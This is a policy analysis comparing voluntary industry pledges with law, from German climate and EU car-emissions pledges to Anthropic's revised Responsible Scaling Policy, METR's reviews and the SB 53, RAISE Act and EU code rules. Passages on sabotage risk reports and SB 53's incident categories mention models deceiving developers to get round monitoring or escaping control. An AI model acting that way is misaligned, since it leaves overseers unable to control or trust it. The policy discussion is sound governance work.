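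In March 1995, shortly before the first UN climate conference under the 1992 convention opened in Berlin, German industry associations published a declaration on climate protection. They promised to cut their specific carbon dioxide emissions, meaning emissions per unit of output, by "up to" 20% from 1987 levels by 2005. An industry that cut its specific emissions by 20% while increasing production by 25% would emit as much as before. The government's target was to cut total emissions by 25 to 30% over the same period.

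The economists Kohlhaas and Praetorius reported in *Selbstverpflichtungen und Klimaschutz* that industry had repeatedly offered voluntary commitments as an alternative to a planned tax on energy and carbon dioxide and a planned heat-use ordinance, which would have made companies use more of their waste heat. The two economists thought that German law left little room for exempting companies from either measure in exchange for promises.

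After the declaration, members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, asked the government whether it had promised to give up the heat-use ordinance, fuel consumption rules for cars and a general energy tax. The question doesn't prove that there was a deal. But *Erklärung der deutschen Wirtschaft zur Klimavorsorge* (Fischedick, Kristóf and colleagues, 1995), a critique from the Wuppertal Institute, called the shelving of the ordinance the declaration's "political price". The government also treated the declaration as part of its own policy, listing it in a document sent to the Bundestag among the especially effective measures it had chosen for an emergency programme on carbon dioxide.

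Economists at the German Institute for Economic Research argued at the time that industry's offer was inadequate for the government's target (Kohlhaas, Praetorius and Ziesing 1995, *"Selbstverpflichtung" der Wirtschaft zur CO2-Reduktion*). They said that if the government gave up broad, binding measures in return, people would have to conclude that it no longer meant to reach the target.

The declaration had the wide membership that Malhotra and colleagues later found effective. The associations behind the 1996 version, listed by the European Environment Agency, covered industries from sugar to oil refining. The electricity association alone represented 99% of public electricity generation. By then, industry had improved the text by dropping the words "up to", moving the starting year to 1990 and accepting outside monitoring. The critics had therefore secured a better promise, but no law.

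The heat-use ordinance never came into force. The energy tax took effect in April 1999, after a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had replaced the government that accepted the declaration. Manufacturers at first paid only a fifth of the new rates on most of their electricity and heating fuel. The declaration doesn't fully explain the tax's delay, since Germany had wanted a tax across the European Union and several other governments resisted one. It is more directly linked to the ordinance's failure, because the German government could have adopted the ordinance by itself.

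### The carmakers' promise on carbon dioxide

European carmakers made a similar promise in 1998, with a target that was much easier to check. Their association, ACEA, committed to cutting the average emissions of new cars sold in the European Union from about 186 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre in 1995 to 140 grams by 2008. Japanese and Korean manufacturers later promised to reach the same figure by 2009, so nearly every company selling cars in Europe took part.

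The carmakers presented the promise as a full substitute for new regulation of fuel consumption. The European Commission accepted it, but said it would propose a law if they missed the target or made too little progress. The Union had wanted an average of 120 grams by 2005, or 2010 at the latest, and hoped taxes and better information for buyers would close the gap between the promise and that goal.

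Progress was good at first, largely because more Europeans bought diesel cars, which use less fuel. The companies reached their interim target for 2003. Improvement then slowed as cars became heavier and more powerful, and in early 2007 the Commission announced that it would legislate. The average for 2008 was about 154 grams, so the industry had made roughly 70% of the promised reduction.

In April 2009 the Union adopted a binding regulation that required an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and fined manufacturers for each gram above their limit. Official emissions then fell about twice as fast as they had under the promise, reaching roughly 120 grams in 2015. Some of this improvement appeared only in laboratory tests, because the gap between emissions in official tests and in ordinary driving grew considerably over the same years.

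The promise probably produced some reductions, and its failure helped the Commission argue for a law. The promise also gave officials a decade of data on what carmakers could achieve. But the law came eleven years after the promise, and its limit for 2015 was looser than the one the Union had wanted for 2005.

### Delay or prevention

The car and German energy tax cases are better described as delay than prevention, while the heat-use ordinance is closer to prevention. No one can be sure what the government would have done without a pledge in any of the three cases. German ministers might have abandoned the ordinance anyway during the recession and high unemployment of the 1990s, and carmakers might have defeated an emissions law in 1998.

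The car industry promised to meet a single numerical target by a set date, and the Commission had said in advance what it would do if companies missed it, so everyone could see when to stop waiting. The German declaration was harder to judge because "up to 20%" would have allowed almost any result. A pledge is therefore less likely to put off a law indefinitely if failure is easy to recognise and a government has already committed to a response. The Seoul commitments on AI include a date for publishing a safety framework, but no comparable measure of whether the framework works.

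A delay can still do lasting damage. If a law would be worth 10 a year to the public and a pledge is worth 4, the public loses 30 when the law is delayed by five years, even if it eventually passes in full. Carbon dioxide from the extra fuel also stays in the atmosphere after the rules have improved. For AI, the harm depends on what happens during the delay, because a law that arrives five years late could be of little use if the disaster it was meant to prevent has already happened.

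Delaying rules also has benefits when officials know little about a technology. A law written too early may require tests that soon become useless, as many of the quick biology tests for AI models did. In such cases, voluntary measures are better compared with a law that a government could competently have written at the time.

### Voluntary commitments in arguments over AI laws

In November 2023, within months of the first White House commitments, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for foundation models with voluntary codes of conduct in the European Union's nearly finished AI Act. Foundation models are the general-purpose models on which other AI products are built. The three governments called their proposal "mandatory self-regulation" and wanted no penalties at first. They feared that binding rules would hold back European companies, including Mistral in France and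 Aleph Alpha in Germany. The attempt failed, and the final Act includes binding duties for such models.

The debate over SB 1047 in California the following year fits the forestalling view less neatly. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue over serious harm. By then the leading American developers had signed the White House commitments, and several had signed the Seoul ones.

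The bill's best-known opponents relied mainly on other arguments. OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that the federal government should regulate the most serious risks, and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Meta worried about liability for models that anyone can download and alter. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, partly because methods for testing models were still immature.

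The bill's author, Scott Wiener, made the most use of the companies' promises. He replied to OpenAI that the bill only asked large developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, as they had already committed to do. Dana and Nadler's results suggest that this argument could be persuasive, since companies find it hard to call a practice impossible after promising to follow it. Wiener's description fitted the testing requirement much better than the audits or the attorney general's powers.

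California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite the voluntary commitments. In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill for covering only the largest models and for ignoring whether a model was used in a risky setting. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. The commitments may have made the veto easier to defend, but his stated reasons don't show that they caused it.

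OpenAI came closer to offering an explicit exchange in March 2025, in its proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan. It suggested that companies could voluntarily work with the federal government, including by giving it access to their models for testing, and receive protection from state AI laws in return. OpenAI noted that state legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills that year. The arrangement would have both reduced the demand for state rules and stopped them from applying, through federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

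OpenAI made a narrower request in August 2025, while California was considering SB 53. In a letter to Newsom, it proposed that the state treat a developer as meeting its requirements if the developer had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, both of which are voluntary. It argued that companies shouldn't have to satisfy several overlapping sets of rules, which is a reasonable concern. But a company free to leave such an agreement at any time would have a weaker obligation than one bound by state law, unless leaving also ended the exemption.

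### Companies that asked for laws

Wanting to hold off stronger rules can't explain everything AI companies have done, because some have supported legislation. In May 2023, two months before the White House commitments, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. OpenAI later opposed SB 1047, perhaps because the commitments had reduced its interest in regulation. It could equally have preferred federal rules, or found a general idea more attractive than a detailed bill.

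Anthropic's position on SB 1047 is better evidence for the supporters' view. It told Newsom in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It noted that several leading developers already had safety policies, but others had none or had been vague, and nothing stopped a company from making misleading statements about its policy. Anthropic thus used both the voluntary practice and its gaps to argue for a law. It later endorsed SB 53 on similar grounds, arguing that without a common requirement, competition could lead companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

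Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive. Dana and Nadler mention research on firms that adopt strict measures hoping to trigger tougher regulation and raise their rivals' costs. But such a motive can't explain Elon Musk's support for SB 1047, since his company xAI had not yet published a safety framework.

A company can weaken a law that it supports. Anthropic first asked for substantial changes to SB 1047, and legislators accepted several of them. They dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. These changes may have made the bill more practical and more likely to pass. They also brought it closer to what Anthropic was already doing.

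This suggests a kind of forestalling that would not show up in a count of bills. Suppose campaigners have a 50% chance of passing a strict law worth 100 to the public. Companies then support a mild law based on their own practices, which is worth 45 and has a 90% chance of passing, and legislators drop the strict one. The public's expected gain falls from 50 to 40.5, even though some law is now much more likely to pass. If the strict law had only a 30% chance, replacing it with the mild one would raise the expected gain from 30 to 40.5.

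Nobody knows those probabilities for AI or can work them out from public letters and speeches. Better evidence would come from legislators who dropped their support for a strict bill because companies made a pledge. The White House accord of 2026 could provide a test, since companies signed it while Congress was considering binding rules.

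## What happened to the promise to pause

The pledge to pause is probably the hardest promise to keep in any safety framework, because a company has to stop training or releasing a model while its competitors continue, and may not know for how long. Anthropic made one of the firmest early pledges. Its Responsible Scaling Policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, so the changes are unusually easy to follow.

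### The pledge from 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", each stricter than the last. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The policy specified the second and third levels in detail. The promise also covered the fourth and higher levels, which Anthropic later said it had deliberately left largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards models several generations away would need.

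Version 2.0, of October 2024, kept the pledge, which the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". But Anthropic loosened several of the rules around it. Previously, the policy automatically required stricter safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive on its own, whereas version 2.0 required only further testing and faster preparation.

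Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted to several lapses. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and in one area it did not design them to show the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking. The new version of the policy doubled the interval between rounds of tests and dropped the fixed margin, so Anthropic dealt with two of the lapses partly by relaxing the rules it had failed to meet.

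Anthropic then made two smaller revisions. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to have tests ready for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. In May it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model, from the threats that its third level of security had to withstand. Anthropic said the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, much more than from theft. That is plausible, but Anthropic activated the third level the same month, so the security standard became easier to meet just as it began to apply.

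### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. The strictest safeguards are now among the recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

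Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could dramatically speed up AI research.

- Anthropic is clearly ahead. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
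- Every competitor is careful. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all rivals with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers the case in which rivals are close behind and at least one has weak safeguards, which is when competition is most likely to push companies into taking risks. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

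| | September 2023 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses development and release | Anthropic must delay only if it is clearly ahead or every rival is careful | Same, but Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases |
| Safeguards for future models | Set by safety level, with the higher levels mostly undefined | Recommendations for the industry, plus Anthropic's own plans | Same |
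| Roadmap of safety goals | None | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on | Same |
| Risk reports | None | Every three to six months | Same, and Anthropic must disclose each redaction |
| Who sees the full report | No report | All staff with regular clearance | At least 200 employees |
| Outside review of reports | No report | Compulsory if a heavily redacted report covers a highly capable model | Same, and the company's trust can also demand a review |

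The rewrite added real obligations. In each risk report, Anthropic must describe the dangers its models pose, what it has done about them, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the report. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must approve it too. Outside reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. But Anthropic describes the contents of the roadmap as public goals and "not hard commitments".

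Some later changes are hard to classify as stronger or weaker. In February, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons applied to a model that could significantly help a team make something far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May, it has applied to a model that could replace the world-leading specialist such a team would otherwise have to recruit, even if the weapon is only comparable to COVID-19. A model now has to be more capable to cross the threshold, but the harm can be smaller.

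### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic justified the rewrite partly by saying that its tests gave ambiguous results and that governments acted slowly. It also argued that no company could supply some of the safeguards alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that described security able to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Under the old pledge, Anthropic might have had to wait indefinitely for safeguards it could not build.

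Anthropic could have avoided openly rewriting its policy by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet easily. It rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have found loose definitions much harder to notice than an open rewrite, so the choice counts in Anthropic's favour.

Anthropic's broader argument was that a lone pause could make the world less safe. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument has some force, but any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use it against almost any delay. Its strength depends on how long the pause would last and how far ahead the company is.

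Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It had met the third level of safeguards at what it called reasonable cost, and changed the pledge because it expected the next levels to be much harder.

The reasons given for the rewrite support different changes. Ambiguous tests are a good reason to use broader evidence, or to act before a test gives a clear answer, as Anthropic says it did when its models approached a threshold. They don't explain why a pause should depend on what competitors do. That change rests on the collective action argument, and companies already knew about competition in 2023.

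### Whether the pledge was binding

On the day of the rewrite, someone at Anthropic published a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the writer expected some people to be upset, and conceded that it had "been easy to get the impression" that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it was preventing itself from changing course later.

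Critics can trace that impression to the company's own words. Anthropic called the pledge a commitment in 2024, and in 2026 it said it had hoped the policy would "compel us" to treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models. A rule cannot compel a company that is free to rewrite it, unless rewriting it would hurt the company. The LessWrong commenter who complained that the first version did not strictly require a pause noticed this weakness early.

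Anthropic probably benefited from the belief that its pause pledge was binding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. The company then changed the pledge's terms before they required it to pause. A recruit who chose Anthropic in 2024 partly for the pledge could reasonably feel misled two years later, even though the company had followed its own procedure for amendments.

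### Learning, hollowing out or breach

The rewrite did not breach the policy's text, because it allowed revision and Anthropic had not yet reached the point at which it would have had to pause. The company had found that fixed lists of tests went out of date, and that writing a detailed report helped its own staff understand the risks. The new reports and outside reviews build on that experience.

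The pause pledge is more accurately described as hollowed out. The policy kept its name and its place on Anthropic's website, but its central duty became conditional on facts about other companies. Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length, which was more honest than quietly deleting the pledge but does not restore the duty.

None of the three tests shows that the pledge was durable. It was never tested by sacrifice, because Anthropic had its safeguards ready in 2025 and rewrote the pledge before the harder levels arrived. It also did little to bind other companies. Several of their frameworks set no conditions for halting development, and Anthropic cited its rivals' likely conduct as a reason for the rewrite. Anthropic has had the same chief executive throughout, so the only informative change of leaders is the change of government. Anthropic listed Washington's shift towards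 competitiveness and economic growth among its reasons, which suggests that the pledge had depended on a friendlier political climate.

### Rivals' conduct in other frameworks

Other companies had made their safeguards depend on competitors before Anthropic did. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

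Google DeepMind went further in the version of its framework that it published in February 2025. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry, arguing that they do little for society unless everyone applies them, and said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In Meta's first framework, published the same month, the most serious category covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a Meta model might not qualify if a rival's model or some other tool already made that outcome possible.

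The clauses differ in how easily an outsider could check them. OpenAI's depends on a rival's release, which is public, and OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment it made in response. Nobody outside Google DeepMind could say how many companies would have to adopt similar protocols before it considered itself bound. Anthropic's clauses require it to judge how close its competitors are to building a certain kind of model, and those competitors have strong reasons to keep that secret.

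A conditional promise can still be useful. If each company will match the others' safeguards and can see what they are doing, all of them can be careful without falling behind. Anthropic hopes its clauses will have this effect, provided that developers show their safety work clearly enough for rivals to trust it. Without such evidence, each company can cite the others as its reason for going ahead.

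### What the framework still changed

A framework can change what a company does without forcing it to pause. The clearest case is the safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025. Anthropic had published its plans for these safeguards in October 2024, while it was still building them. The plans included programs that screen questions and answers, slower checks for patterns of misuse, and a procedure for responding when someone found a way round the defences. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic planned to require staff to get a colleague's approval before using them, and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

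Anthropic turned the safeguards on without being sure its models needed them, which is how if-then commitments should work according to Karnofsky's primer. It might have installed some of the same protections anyway, for fear of bad publicity or lawsuits. But it spent seven months preparing for a specified standard, which is fairly good evidence that the policy affected what its engineers worked on.

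The policy also had some effect just before the rewrite. It required Anthropic to write a case about the risk of sabotage by any model that could automate a certain amount of AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, keeping a promise it had made when it launched the previous model.

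Since the rewrite, Anthropic has met some of its public goals. By April 2026 it had launched the experimental security projects on its first roadmap. It also aimed to build an internal method that would find ways round its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing the method with the outsiders' work from April to September. The goal was not trivial, since the company had expressed only moderate confidence that it would succeed. Still, Anthropic chooses the goals and judges whether it has met them, and the roadmap does not require it to stop training if it misses one.

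The safeguards have also failed for a long time without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its screening for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic then raised its earlier estimate of that risk, though not above "low". A company can formally keep a promise to maintain a safeguard even while the safeguard has a gap. But Anthropic might never have disclosed the gap publicly if its new policy had not required it to report on how its safeguards had performed.

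### What METR found in the risk reports

METR, which introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, has become one of the main outside checks on Anthropic's framework. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophe was very unlikely to result from its models automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR then prepared an updated review in anticipation of changes and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the same lines (METR, 2026).

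The terms of these reviews matter as much as their conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed part of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For two reviews published on 5 November, METR had much wider access to internal information and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers.

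That is a reasonable concern if faster AI development is the danger. It also means the public has to trust METR on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is the question that matters most for the policy.

### The threshold Anthropic crossed in November

The policy treats AI that accelerates AI research as especially serious because it could bring every other danger sooner. Under the July version, Anthropic crosses the threshold for this capability if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. At twice the pace, one year brings as much progress as two years did before. For example, if computing power and efficiency each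 used to triple in a year, their combined effect grew ninefold, and at double the pace it would grow 81-fold in a year.

Anthropic has revised the definition several times. In the July version, it clarified that the threshold is not met if progress stays at its usual rate, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic argued that progress in that situation might well stay steady rather than speed up. This fits the policy's concern with runaway improvement, but it also means AI could be doing a large share of the research before the threshold applies.

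In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably sped up its research, though by a factor of less than two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with what METR had seen in the private version. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate about the central estimate but left out most of the uncertainty.

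METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it made its next statements in filings for investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus in which the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's reviews, Anthropic said in a further amendment that it had met the threshold, judging by its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". These two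 statements are compatible because the
 amendment was about where the company's research was heading, not about that model alone.

METR's findings may have influenced the decision, though the earlier prospectus shows that Anthropic was already considering it. The company declared that it had crossed a threshold before it could identify a model that had clearly done so. It made this declaration in a document that exposes it to lawsuits if it misleads investors. A company that only wanted to avoid obligations could have cited the uncertainty as a reason to wait.

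But the declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its own plans for this threshold are security research, closer monitoring of its internal AI development, alignment assessments, and risk reports with outside review, and it had already started or finished some of this work. Its two promises to delay depend on rivals. The first applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, which it could hardly have because, as Amodei has said, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If competitors could soon catch up, the *second* promise requires strong evidence that all of them have their risks under control, which Anthropic would also struggle to find.

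The rewrite made a practical difference within nine months. The 2023 pledge would have required Anthropic to pause if the safeguards for this level were not ready. Nobody can say whether they would have been ready, because the company never finished defining them.

### A delay that the policy did not require

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and the White House accord later that month encouraged similar steps across the industry. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

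These statements did not produce an immediate slowdown. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Work begun before the statements could account for some of that increase.

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). No security incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given how close the leading companies are to one another.

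Anthropic's six-week delay of a model is the best evidence so far that an AI company will give up time for safety, and sceptics would not have predicted it. It also appears to conflict with the argument behind the rewrite, which was that Anthropic could not commit to pausing alone because others might go ahead. Others were free to go ahead during this delay too. The two positions can be reconciled, because a six-week delay is much easier to survive than an open-ended wait for security that no company can yet build. But Anthropic did not promise a limited delay in February, although it could have.

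Outsiders also can't tell when the training would otherwise have begun, or whether the company had other reasons to postpone it. Investors do not seem to have minded. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. A single day's price is weak evidence of what a delay will cost, however.

Amodei also announced in the same essay that, for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. He presented this as an experiment and a small first step. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the period could grow. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to the Reuters report.

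Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thought that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. He supposed, optimistically, that self-improving AI might take six more generations of models to become extremely dangerous. A 14-day wait for each would add only 12 weeks in total, and only if researchers could not use the time to make progress with older models.

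Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He hopes to formalise the voluntary steps over time. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current. That version includes neither the six-week delay nor the waiting period, so the company could end both without amending the policy.

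## What survives when a safety framework becomes law

California was the first American state to give safety frameworks legal force. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records. A large developer in California must now have a framework, but it still decides most of what the framework contains.

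### How SB 53 works

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Each of these large developers must write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, protection of model weights and the use of outside assessors. It must also cover the risks from models that the company uses only internally, such as a model getting round the company's oversight. The company has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the law sets no minimum standard for the approach.

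SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, but the public can't see these summaries.

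Under SB 53, a company can change its safety framework whenever it likes, without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so it could apparently release a model under looser rules before the public has seen them. The Seoul commitments already let companies revise their approach as long as they explained why, and SB 53 made the explanation compulsory.

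Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

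A large developer that breaks the law, including by failing to follow its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in this group, the maximum is about 18 hours of revenue. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller developers of frontier models also have to report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

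The law also bars developers from punishing employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations, but only if those employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed the protection. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

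### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The version it passed prohibited companies from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have turned part of the pause pledge into law. It also allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations.

Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act close to California's law and removed the ban on releasing dangerous models.

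The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework (Davis Polk, 2026) and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York also gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write detailed rules. No California agency has comparable power over what frameworks contain, so New York could become stricter without passing another law.

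The European Union published its code of practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies meet binding duties in the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

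The safety chapter has more specific requirements than either state law. Signatories must assess four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take steps such as strengthening its safeguards, restricting it or withdrawing it. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but must send their frameworks and risk reports to the EU's AI Office. The code requires less publication than SB 53, since signatories only have to publish summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

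### What the laws kept

| Element of the voluntary frameworks | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Compulsory, but the company designs the tests | Same | Compulsory, with minimum standards |
| Thresholds | Compulsory, but the company sets the levels | Same | Same |
| Safeguards | Compulsory, but the company chooses them | Same | Must make the risk acceptable by the company's own criteria |
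| Pause | Dropped | Dropped | Kept, but the company decides what risk is acceptable |
| External review | Left to the company, which must disclose how far it used outsiders | Same | Compulsory, with exceptions |
| Incident reporting | Compulsory, usually within 15 days | Compulsory, within 72 hours | Compulsory, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowing | Protection for some safety staff | No separate protection | No retaliation, and yearly reminders of the company's policy |

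Incident reporting gained the most from becoming law. Companies had promised to share information about risks, but now they must report incidents to a public authority by set deadlines.

The pause pledge lost the most when safety frameworks became law. California's SB 53 required thresholds but left out conditions for halting a release. That omission is hard to explain as legislators copying only what was already common, since METR counted as many frameworks with halting conditions as with thresholds. Thresholds are much easier for a company to publish, and they commit it to little unless something has to happen when a model crosses them.

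A pause pledge can have legal force in California if a company puts it in its safety framework, because the company must follow the framework while it is in effect. But the company can delete the pledge as long as it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

Governments have meanwhile converged on the published safety framework itself. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, describes such frameworks as an emerging consensus, even though Washington has turned against state regulation. This is a success for the people who promoted frameworks in 2023, but a much smaller one for anyone who mainly wanted companies to stop when their safeguards weren't ready.

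### Whether the law rewards vague promises

A law that requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks may encourage them to promise less. Suppose a company could promise either to have outsiders test every major model or to "seek outside input where appropriate". If it expects to break the first promise once in every ten releases, and each breach costs $1 million, that promise costs an average of $100,000 per release. The vaguer promise costs almost nothing, so the company can reduce its legal risk by changing the wording without improving its conduct.

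A developer with billions of dollars in revenue would hardly notice a $100,000 penalty. Its lawyers might worry more that a finding against it would help investors or injured people in other lawsuits, so they may advise vague wording in its safety framework.

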